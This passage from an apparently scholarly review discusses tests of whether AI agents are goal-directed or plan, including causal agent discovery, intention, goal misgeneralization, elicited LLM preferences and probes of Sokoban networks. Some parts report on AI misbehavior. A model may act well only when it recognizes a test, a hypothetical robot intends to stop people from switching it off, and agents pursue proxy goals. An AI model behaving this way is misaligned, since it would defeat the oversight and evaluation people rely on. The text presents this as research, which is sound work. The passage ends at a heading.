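Schulz and Scheuber set out a more complete test in a paper on when experiments with AI agents can tell psychiatrists something about people. Their example is compulsive behavior, in which someone repeats an action despite its unwanted consequences. They have not run the experiment, which would go as follows:

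1. Give a language-model agent rewards for particular responses to particular cues. Train one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer.
2. Devalue an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is now worthless.
3. Test both copies without feedback, so that they can't learn from the test.
4. Ask which response earns which outcome.
5. Inside the network, switch off the pathway that leads directly from cue to response, and test again.

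An agent counts as goal-directed if it stops responding for the worthless outcome. If it continues, the later steps help show whether its knowledge of what each response earns is too weak to guide it or a habit is overriding that knowledge.

| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Brief and extended training | The agent ignores devaluation after both | The agent ignores devaluation only after extended training |
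| Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Impaired | Intact |
| Switching off the pathway from cue to response | The agent still ignores devaluation | The agent responds to devaluation again |

Schulz and Scheuber also propose two checks on what the agent may have learned from reading. In the first, the experimenter gives an untrained copy of the agent a description of the training history. If the copy behaves like the trained agent, the experiment can't distinguish the effects of training from those of reading about it. Before running this check, the experimenter must confirm on a separate task that the copy can use such descriptions.

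In the second check, at least two language models from other developers read the input and predict the result. If they predict it correctly, someone who knew only the literature would have expected it too. Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a published experiment where GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read a relaxation text. Three models from other developers predicted changes of the same direction and size in a person, so the scores can't show whether GPT-4 was in an anxiety-like state or was continuing the text in a likely way.

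Schulz and Scheuber think forecasts might also predict the behavior of an agent with excess habit, since texts about habits describe that behavior. They therefore put most weight on switching off the pathway, which changes the network but not its input. This test requires separate components for goals and habits, and they say current networks rarely have components that investigators can tell apart.

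Even if all these steps worked, they would not show that an agent plans. An agent that stores which outcome each response earns, and looks up what that outcome is now worth, would pass the devaluation test without considering any sequence of actions. To detect planning, an experimenter would need to use a task with at least two steps and change where one of them leads.

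## Causal tests: changing what actions lead to and watching the policy

Some of the tests on rats and people change where an action leads and check whether the subject adjusts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A company that sets its prices to maximize profit is an agent under this definition, because it would change them if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

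### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram shows how an agent's decision affects what the agent cares about. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for utilities (outcomes the agent wants for their own sake) and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one variable directly influences another, and a dashed arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

Researchers use these diagrams to look for bad incentives in a training setup before training. This works only if the diagram is accurate, and DeepMind (2022) presented the paper by Kenton and colleagues as a way to check its accuracy.

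The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. In the diagram, an arrow runs from a square (the mouse's choice) to a circle (its position), and another runs from the circle to a diamond (getting the cheese).

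This diagram doesn't show what the mouse would do if the ice or the cheese changed. A mechanized causal graph therefore adds a variable for the rule behind each ordinary variable. The rules are p for the position, q for the cheese, and the mouse's decision rule for its choice. Kenton and colleagues call these added variables mechanisms, but the variables describe only how one thing depends on others, not what happens inside the mouse's head.

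If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

| p | q | Chance of cheese going right | Chance going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |

A mouse that learns of each change and wants the cheese will choose as the last column shows. Its decision rule depends on both p and q, so the mechanized graph has an arrow from each to the decision rule. The mouse can learn of a change by playing many rounds under the new conditions. The investigator records its choices once it has stopped learning.

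### The discovery procedure

An investigator who doesn't know which variables are decisions or utilities can find out by experiment:

1. Choose the variables, and specify how to measure and set each of them and the rule behind it.
2. For every pair, hold everything else fixed, change one and see whether the other responds. Draw an arrow if it does.
3. For each arrow from A's rule to B's rule, cut A off from everything that A affects. Check whether B's rule still responds to changes in A's rule.
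4. Restore A's effects and cut B off from everything that B affects. Check whether the response disappears.
5. If the arrow passes both checks, mark A as a utility and B as a decision.

Suppose A is the cheese and B is the mouse's choice. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the graph, so there is nothing to cut in step 3, and the mouse still responds when the cheese moves. In step 4, the investigator makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse then has no reason to choose differently when the cheese moves, so the response disappears. The cheese is therefore a utility and the choice is a decision.

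The mouse's position fails step 3. If the mouse is equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up, it stops responding to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. The MEG score of MacDermott and colleagues can't distinguish means from ends, since a means can score as high as its end.

Step 4 excludes things that change regardless of the effects of the change. For example, a lock rusts and gets stiffer in damp weather, but it would rust just as much if nobody used the door.

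Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions, including that agents choose optimally after every intervention and that the investigator can impose any rule on any variable. Real systems don't meet these conditions, so a failure to respond is hard to interpret. If q falls only from 0.9 to 0.6, going right still gives the better chance, 55% to 45%, so even a mouse that chooses optimally won't change its choice. An imperfect mouse might also fail to respond because it misunderstood the change or couldn't work out what to do. As *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out, such failures can look the same from outside as having the wrong objective.

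Kenton and colleagues also apply the method to a proposed content recommender. To remove any incentive to change users' opinions, its designers reward it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. If the designers built that model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions, and so change what the recommender learns to show. The design looks safe in the ordinary diagram, but the mechanized graph shows this path, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence on the user.

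The results depend on which variables the investigator includes. In one of their examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. With all three variables in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the utility. If the investigator leaves out the readings, the thermometer becomes the utility. This supports Rajcic and Søgaard's view that such verdicts depend on an observer's model.

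### The thermostat and its designer

A thermostat turns on a heater when the room falls below 20°C. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room instead. At 18°C the thermostat turns it on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves it on. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have designed it differently if they had known that the heater cooled rooms.

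They treat reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, the same way. The whole training process counts as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. The policy itself generally doesn't count as an agent once its weights are frozen after training.

The definition therefore gives different answers depending on whether a system has to adapt while it runs or can adapt by being made again.

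| System | Adapts while it runs | Adapts if made again |
|---|---|---|
| Rock in a pipe | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | Yes, through its designers |
| Stored table of the best moves in a game | No | Yes, if someone recalculates it |
| Searchless chess program | No | Yes, with new training data |
| AlphaZero with its tree search | At least partly, if someone gives it the new rules | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues' network | Yes, when a different screen starts to pay | Yes |
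| Spinal reflex | No | Yes, through evolution |

If remaking counts, the category becomes very broad and includes a bottle cap together with its designer, as well as most of what evolution has produced. Kenton and colleagues accept this and say that simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. This reasonably explains where the thermostat's usefulness comes from, but it is little help in predicting what an existing thermostat will do in a house with unusual wiring.

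If only adaptation at run time counts, frozen networks with memory are hard to classify. Wang and colleagues' network switches symbols when the rewards change, although its weights stay the same. Its rule for the current round has changed, but the complete rule, which maps everything it has seen to its next action, hasn't. The same problem arises for a language model whose prompt describes a change, and for a lookup table with entries for whole histories, if some of those histories reveal the change. If investigators looked only at the complete rule, no frozen system would count as adapting, so they have to decide over what period to look for a change.

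Ryan Carey, who has worked on causal influence diagrams with Tom Everitt, a coauthor of the paper, raised a related problem in a comment on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which summarizes the paper. To apply the definition to a physical system, someone must first decide what counts as its policy. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts, and doubted there was an objectively right answer. He thought the definition was more useful for showing how hard it is to identify agents than for identifying them.

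Everitt replied that a repeated game offers a natural division, because the policy is whatever carries over from one round to the next. In his view, a reflex gets its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. He wanted to distinguish "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. People would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, while an ant probably wouldn't quite qualify.

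A comment on *Discovering Agents* objects that people can change their policy after a single event, and that others expect them to. For example, a driver who narrowly avoids a crash may resolve never to text while driving again. One round of the game is then enough to change the policy, which blurs the line between ordinary variables and mechanisms.

### Intention as a reason for acting

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) uses similar interventions to define intention. An agent intends to cause an outcome when another action would be at least as good for the agent if that action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome.

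In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays $50,000 and the garage is worth $30,000 to him, so he gains $20,000 from the fire.

- If he were certain to get the insurance money without a fire, doing nothing would gain him $50,000. He would no longer want the fire, so he intended to get the money.
- If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed without a fire, doing nothing would gain him $0. He would still want the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

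Someone may also have several reasons for an action, none of which is enough alone. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make another action as good as the one chosen.

Intended outcomes include means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee may need to get beans, run the espresso machine and stop people from switching it off. It intends all of these outcomes, because it could skip the step for any that were guaranteed anyway. Kenton and colleagues' procedure would mark only the coffee as a utility. Intention is the more useful concept for questions about power-seeking, because the worry is mostly about what a system does as a means to something else.

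This definition depends on what the agent believes and wants, which an investigator usually can't observe. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioral version, in which the investigator fixes the outcome in advance and sees whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always chooses optimally and departs from an alternative only when it gains something by doing so.

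They apply the behavioral version to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of the trained agent, it ignored the coin and kept going to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behavior. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route.

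In this example, the test gives opposite results depending on whether the agent is retrained after the coin is moved. The frozen agent ignores where the coin is, but training with coins elsewhere produces a different policy, so the coin counts as a utility for the training process. An investigator who allowed retraining would find the goal the designers intended and could miss what the agent had learned to do.

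Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. In each case they changed the prompt so that an outcome was already certain.

| First prompt | Added information | Change in GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A user thinks he is having a heart attack and asks about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | It recommends aspirin instead of telling him to call for help |
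| GPT-4 has to make a user say "banana" | The user has just said "banana" | It stops hinting |
| The same | The user has just said "apple" | None; it keeps hinting at a banana |
| A user asks for a translation of French instructions for making an explosive | The user already knows how to make it | It refuses to translate |

On a simple reading, the last case shows that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized the purpose of the instructions until the user named the explosive, in which case the teaching was unintentional. Or it may have recognized their purpose from the start, and the new wording shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

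The case shows a weakness in all tests that use prompts. The added sentence was meant to fix one outcome, but it also gave GPT-4 new information and words associated with refusals. The other results might have similar causes. For example, a model could recommend aspirin because people often recommend it once help is coming.

Ward and colleagues also treat any change in the meaning of GPT-4's answer as a change of policy. By that standard, a thermostat would seem to intend to warm the room, because it turns the heater off once a stove has warmed it. They acknowledge that their behavioral definition covers a very broad range of systems, and think it fits better when a system more closely resembles a rational agent.

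### More than observation, less than a mechanism

Causal tests improve on behavioral measures that use only a record of what a system did. Kenton and colleagues point out that the method of Orseau and colleagues might classify a rock as an agent because its size is optimal for blocking a pipe. MEG likewise can't distinguish a stored table of moves through a maze from a program that searches for a route. If someone blocks a corridor and tells both systems, only the program can find a new route. Causal tests also make it harder to invent a goal that fits the system's behavior, because the goal has to explain what the system does in several altered worlds.

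But a system can adapt without planning. Suppose a gambling program chooses between two slot machines by tracking its average winnings from each and playing the one with the higher average. If someone swaps the payouts, the averages gradually change and the program switches machines. Kenton and colleagues work through an algorithm of this general kind, and their procedure marks its choice of machine as a decision. Yet the program has no model of the machines beyond the two averages and never considers a sequence of actions.

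If an investigator lets the system finish learning before measuring its choices, it can adapt to the change by trial and error, without planning. Devaluation tests prevent this by withholding feedback. A causal test could do the same if the investigator told the system about the change and recorded only its next choice. The system could still choose correctly by following a fixed rule for responding to that kind of message.

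The causal definition is therefore best understood as a demanding version of the behavioral criterion. It depends on what a system would do under many conditions, not on how the system does it. Several of the same researchers make this fairly explicit in a later post, *Agency from a causal perspective*, in which MacDermott, Fox and colleagues interpret agency as acting as if trying to steer the world in a particular direction.

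*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper, proposes intervention-based tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from systems with mechanisms that store and stabilize information about goals. These tests are closer to the mechanistic criterion, and applying them to a neural network would probably require intervening on its activations. Finding a stored goal still wouldn't show that the system plans, since it could store where it should end up and get there by habit.

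### The cost of running the procedure

In the discussion of his post, zac_kenton estimated that the work grows with the square of the number of variables, because the procedure checks every pair. But for each pair, it may also have to try every combination of settings for the other variables before it can conclude that no arrow exists. With n variables that have two settings each, this can take up to n × 2^(n−1) experiments. The mouse example has three ordinary variables and three mechanisms, so it could take up to 192 experiments. Ten ordinary variables and their mechanisms could require more than 10 million, not counting the checks in steps 3 and 4. The investigator can save work by combining variables or by using a more efficient method with stronger assumptions.

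For a large model, the main work in a test depends on whether retraining counts as adapting. If it does, each change to the environment may need its own training run, and even the four rows of the mouse table would mean training the model four times. Testing a frozen model takes much less compute, since the investigator only has to change a prompt or a simulated environment and run the model again. She then has to check that the model has processed the change correctly and that nothing else in the prompt explains its response.

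Kenton and colleagues worked out their examples by reasoning about them rather than experimenting on trained systems. Everitt wrote in the same discussion that the work's main value was conceptual, and that whether practical algorithms existed was "almost irrelevant". Ward and colleagues' exchanges with GPT-4 seem to come closest to a causal test on a large model. The exchanges show that such tests are easy to try, but the researchers changed one outcome at a time in a handful of conversations, which is far from the full procedure.

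## Whether observed behavior predicts behavior in new situations

Every behavioral test described so far uses situations that an investigator has watched or can set up. Arguments about danger from advanced AI mostly concern situations nobody has seen, such as one where a system has so much power that people can no longer correct it. The behavioral criterion helps those arguments only if a system that has acted like a planner so far will also act like one in those new situations.

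### Shah's objection to relying on the intentional stance

Rohin Shah raised this problem in a comment on a summary of Dennett's work. He generally agreed that people call something an agent when the intentional stance predicts it well. But the usual argument for AI risk claims that a deployed system will do something new that leads to human extinction, because it has the wrong goal. If having a goal only means that the stance has predicted the system reliably, citing the goal explains very little. None of the observed cases involved extinction, so proponents of the argument still have to explain why the stance will keep working in such a different case. Shah suggested that the reason could come from details of the mechanism, from trends across AI systems, or from studying which solutions training tends to favor.

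Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess program that plays without search. An observer who had seen only its openings and middlegames could predict it well by assuming that it plays to win, but would have no reason to expect that it sometimes delays finishing a won game. Someone who knew that its training data gave every forced win the same score, 100%, could have expected this.

The summary's writer replied that an observer can also require the stance to predict behavior in new situations. To make such predictions, the observer will need assumptions about how the system works and what its training favored. The writer thinks these assumptions justify the extrapolation, while the stance still defines what an agent is. Separating these two roles is reasonable, since the failures people fear would look to them like the pursuit of a goal. But the writer concedes Shah's main point, that the stance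 can't support the case for AI risk by itself, and Shah agreed with the reply. Calling a system a planner because of its past behavior therefore describes that behavior, and predicting what it will do in a very different situation requires separate evidence.

### How much a record of behavior settles

Even if the stance keeps working, an observer may not know which beliefs to ascribe. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can infer from a system's behavior about its choices in other environments. They assume that the system always makes the choice that is best according to its world model, and that this model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the training environment. They also assume that the observer knows what the system is trying to maximize and has seen the results of every available decision.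 The world model is a mathematical description that fits the system's choices, so their conclusions don't depend on the system's internals.

In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Blood pressure also affects recovery. In the training environment, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI chooses B. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to a level that 40% of the original patients had. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the original record equally well but make different predictions for the new patients.

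| Situation | A works | B works | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% | B |
| Patients on the drug, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Patients on the drug, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

The models make the same predictions for the 40% of patients whose blood pressure the drug leaves unchanged. B works for all of these patients and A for half, which puts B ahead by 20 percentage points across all patients. The record doesn't show how the other 60% would respond at their new blood pressure, and their responses could shift the difference by up to 60 points either way. The AI may therefore believe that B is anywhere from 40 points worse than A to 80 points better.

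An observer can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's known lead is larger than the share of patients whose results in the new situation are unknown. If 70% of patients already had the new blood pressure and their results gave B a 50-point lead, the remaining 30% couldn't reverse it, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose B. A record is therefore more useful when the new situation was already common in it.

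More varied training helps for the same reason. Suppose a new hospital changes both blood pressure and diet, and only 10% of the original patients happened to have the new values of both. The original record leaves 90% of cases open. If the AI has also learned to treat patients in a ward where everyone eats the new diet and 40% have the new blood pressure, that ward's record leaves only 60% open. Bellot and colleagues prove that records from several environments give tighter bounds if the AI correctly predicts the results of its decisions in each one.

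The bounds disappear if the AI learns that something has changed but not how. No record of its past behavior, however long, then rules out any decision. Knowing something about the new population can help the observer predict the decision, but it isn't always enough. For example, if the share of patients with high blood pressure rises from 40% to 90% for unknown reasons, the observer still can't say which treatment the medical AI will choose.

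These results assume an ideal case, and weaker assumptions make prediction harder. For example, the AI might pursue its own idea of health instead of the measure the observer records. If the two agree at least 90% of the time when the recorded measure shows health, the lower limit on B's advantage falls from −40 points to −64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the observer can't rule out any choice.

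### Two goals that fit the same record

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) had already shown such a gap between the recorded goal and the learned one. It gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but seems to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The CoinRun agent described earlier comes from this line of work. It earned points only for reaching the coin, which in training was always next to a wall at the right end of the level. When the coin was moved, the agent ignored it but still avoided obstacles and enemies on its way to the end.

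In the training levels, an agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants to reach the right end make the same moves. An observer who uses Bayes' rule to compare the two goals can't tell them apart by watching another thousand such levels, because each path is equally likely under either goal. Her conclusion depends only on how likely she thought each goal was at the start. A level with the coin in the middle can distinguish the two goals. Suppose an agent that wants the coin would get it 95% of the time, while one heading for the end would run into it by accident 30% of the time. If the agent misses the coin once, the odds shift by a factor of 14 toward the goal of reaching the end, and a second miss raises that factor to 196.

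The reward couldn't distinguish the two goals during training either. Langosco and colleagues expect a system to learn a substitute goal when the substitute coincides with the intended goal in training and is easier to learn. Even in the altered levels, it was unclear whether the agent was moving right or looking for a tall wall. The researchers' further experiments supported moving right.

Other environments produced different substitutes:

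- A mouse trained with cheese always in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Its training had never indicated whether color or shape mattered.
- An agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was always worthwhile. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

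In the last case, something that was useful only as a means had become a goal in its own right.

In CoinRun, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin if just 2% of training levels had it in a random place. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. A little variety was not enough in the maze, where Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

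The training method matters as well as the data. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained with the coin always at the right end, then kept learning in levels where the coin was elsewhere, without any reward information there. It reportedly learned to go for the coin. The two agents had received rewards only in levels where the coin was at the right end, so an observer could not have predicted from their rewarded behavior whether each would pursue the coin or the right end.

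The agents in these experiments moved competently toward a goal, so an observer taking the intentional stance would have predicted them well if she had ascribed that goal to them instead of the one their designers intended. But the results don't show that the agents planned, because they were small networks that chose each move from the current screen, and Langosco and colleagues identified their goals from behavior alone.

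### Preferences elicited from language models

An investigator can ask a language model what it prefers, which gives her evidence about many outcomes that she couldn't arrange. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. They then fitted a utility distribution to each outcome, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability that a model prefers x to y is

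P(x over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model should choose x about 92% of the time.

Larger models' preferences fit this formula better and formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

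Two further tests bear more directly on planning. Mazeika and colleagues described 20 situations in which one state leads to a good or bad outcome with some probability. Larger models increasingly valued the earlier states according to the outcomes they could lead to, but this pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the outcome with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which the paper took as evidence that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. But naming a painting to save is still answering a question about preferences, and the model gives up nothing by answering.

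Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. They told the models in each prompt that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, such as saving a number of people from a terminal illness, if the text won a competition. Other language models judged pairs of texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

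| First prompt compared with second | Judges preferred the first text |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, compared with one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well, compared with no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, compared with "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, compared with no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance, but the second shows that the models could write better essays and that the judges could tell. Letting the models reason before writing didn't improve the essays, and neither did offering to save 1,000 lives. A system that wanted these outcomes and planned for them should have tried harder, so the experiment is good evidence against describing the models that way in this setting. It is weaker evidence about what models want in general, since they may not have believed that a sponsor existed. Zhou and Ackerman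 also didn't test the latest frontier models.

Models' preferences predict some of their other behavior. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that models' donation advice and refusals were in line with their preferences, but that the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, and more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Because the models then had to perform the tasks they chose, these choices are better evidence than answers about imaginary outcomes, but they may not predict how well a model performs the task it gets.

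In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) compared models' choices in 15 simple tests of preference with their choices in three games. In one game, a player decides how many of ten tokens to contribute to a shared fund, which benefits the group at the contributor's expense. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict what models did in the games. However, a description fitted to their choices in one game did predict their choices in the others to some extent.

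Preferences alone can be a poor guide to behavior. A model might contribute little because it cares little about the other player, or because it doesn't look beyond the current round. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated preferences together with how far ahead the model seemed to look, how much it discounted later rounds, how often it repeated its previous choice and how often it chose at random. They point out that a model could produce the fitted pattern without calculating the values in their formula, so correctly predicting its behavior in the next game doesn't establish that it plans.

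### When a model recognizes a test

Investigators' evidence about a model's behavior comes partly from tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental OpenAI run. The increase makes good behavior in tests harder to interpret, though it doesn't mean that the model behaved worse when it thought nobody was testing it. Adding more tests of the same kind won't help if the model recognizes those too.

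If a model thought it was being tested in nearly every recorded case, the record is weak evidence of how it would behave otherwise. A bound based on those cases could mislead the investigator, who may think she has recorded ordinary behavior. A model that plans might have a reason to act well only in tests, if doing so would help it reach its goal later. A model that doesn't plan could also behave differently in tests, for example because its training rewarded caution in prompts that look like safety tests.

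More realistic tests may reduce the problem, but realism limits what an investigator can ask. A participant in the online discussion *do llms have desires* noted that it is hard to convincingly tell a model that human lives depend on an essay. Another participant agreed that researchers have to avoid hinting at what they want, because models notice such hints and act on them.

### Whether knowing the mechanism does better

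Finding search inside a system partly answers Shah's question, because it gives an investigator some reason to expect the system to keep comparing options in new situations. She still doesn't know which option it will choose. Even when Bellot and colleagues assume that a system always picks the best option according to its world model, they can't predict the medical AI's choice. Finding search in the CoinRun agent wouldn't show whether it was searching for coins or for a way to the right.

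To predict the choice, the observer needs to know what the system's objective and world model imply in the new situation. For the medical AI, she would need to know what it believes about how the treatments work at a blood pressure that most of the original patients didn't have. Bellot and colleagues show that partial information can tighten the bounds, such as knowing that a particular measured factor accounts for whatever influences both blood pressure and recovery.

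An observer may correctly conclude that a system plans in familiar situations and still mispredict its behavior in new ones. For example, a chess engine that searches could work out every position that might follow from a board with six queens on each side. But its evaluation network, which was trained on ordinary games, might evaluate those positions inaccurately. An observer who expected good moves would then be wrong, even though the engine was still planning.

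A language model's preferences can depend on the character it is playing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that uses two models' activations to predict which tasks they will choose. The probe scored harmful tasks below harmless ones, but the order reversed when a model played an evil character. A probe trained on the models' usual assistant character also predicted the preferences of other characters, so it seems to detect what the current character favors. An investigator who read the activations only while the model acted as an assistant could badly mispredict what it would do in another role.

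A researcher could take new readings of the system's internal activations in each new situation, but if she can put the system in that situation, she can also watch what it does. Examining the activations is most useful when she can't create the situation, because it would be dangerous or the system would recognize it as a test. For instance, if she could find the activations that represent being in a test, she could change them and see whether the system's behavior changes too.

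## Experiments on the internals of game-playing networks

The two-step task is so short that a few fixed rules can imitate planning on it. That is much harder in the puzzle game Sokoban, where the player moves around a small walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player pushes a box by walking into it but can't pull one, so a box pushed into a corner that isn't a target is stuck there, and the level can't be solved. An early push can therefore ruin a level long before the mistake becomes obvious.

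### Extra time before the first move

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban from reward alone, without giving it a model of the game or a planning procedure. The network, called a DRC, has an internal state laid out like the board, with a separate list of numbers for each square. Each layer updates a square's numbers using those of the squares around it. The main version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. It carries its state over from one move to the next, so it can continue an earlier calculation.

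After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of new levels. I2A, which is designed to simulate future moves, solved 84% in the same tests. The DRC had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its performance dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

Guez and colleagues tested whether the network could use extra time by blocking its moves for up to ten steps at the start of a level, while it kept computing on the unchanged board. Its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network didn't improve. The researchers deliberately judged planning by behavior, and asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that emulates a planner almost perfectly.

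The benefit of extra time is evidence against a fixed mapping from boards to moves, which would give the same answer however long the network waited. But the network's state might just need a few steps to settle. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy and found that extra time helped more on levels with longer solutions, which fits better with the network using the time to work out a solution. On levels that the network solved only with six extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. However, waiting longer than 16 steps slightly reduced its success rate, which would be odd for a standard search program.

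### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside a DRC. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This definition doesn't require a separate model of the environment.

They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction has five possible values, the four directions and "never". A probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square, so it had only 160 weights. Probes that received the raw board instead did much worse, so the probes were probably not solving the puzzle themselves.

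The probes' answers, drawn on the board as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues then kept the agent still for five steps and read the arrows after each of the 15 passes through the layers. The arrows matched the agent's later behavior better with each pass. In some levels, routes grew forward from a box and backward from a target until they met, and several routes grew at once. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method. In other levels, a short route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the short one turned out to be blocked.

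These pictures suggest that the network evaluates plans, but changing the plans gives stronger evidence. Bush and colleagues built two sets of 200 levels, each set from rotations and reflections of 25 designs. Every level had a short route and a long one, which the agent could walk in one set and push a box along in the other. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the results for the network's last layer.

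| What the agent had to do | Success with the probe's weights | Success with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Walk the long way | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Push a box the long way | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The box result is clearer than the walking result, because results with random weights varied widely for walking. The box result is hard to explain unless the network uses these activations to choose its route.

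The effect was smaller in ordinary difficult levels. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test in 2024 on about 24,000 data points and changed a box's direction as intended 49% of the time. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as successful if any alternative direction worked without obviously trapping the box. After they stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. Their probe could also read at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened.

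The same probe helped explain why the network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles, most of which began in the first five steps of a level. At the start of a cycle, the plan they read from the network was worse than at comparable moments in other levels, and it improved faster during the cycle. Making the network wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles. When they replaced a cycle with the same number of waiting steps, the network followed the same path afterward for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Most of the circling therefore seems to give the network time to improve its plan.

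### How the network builds a path

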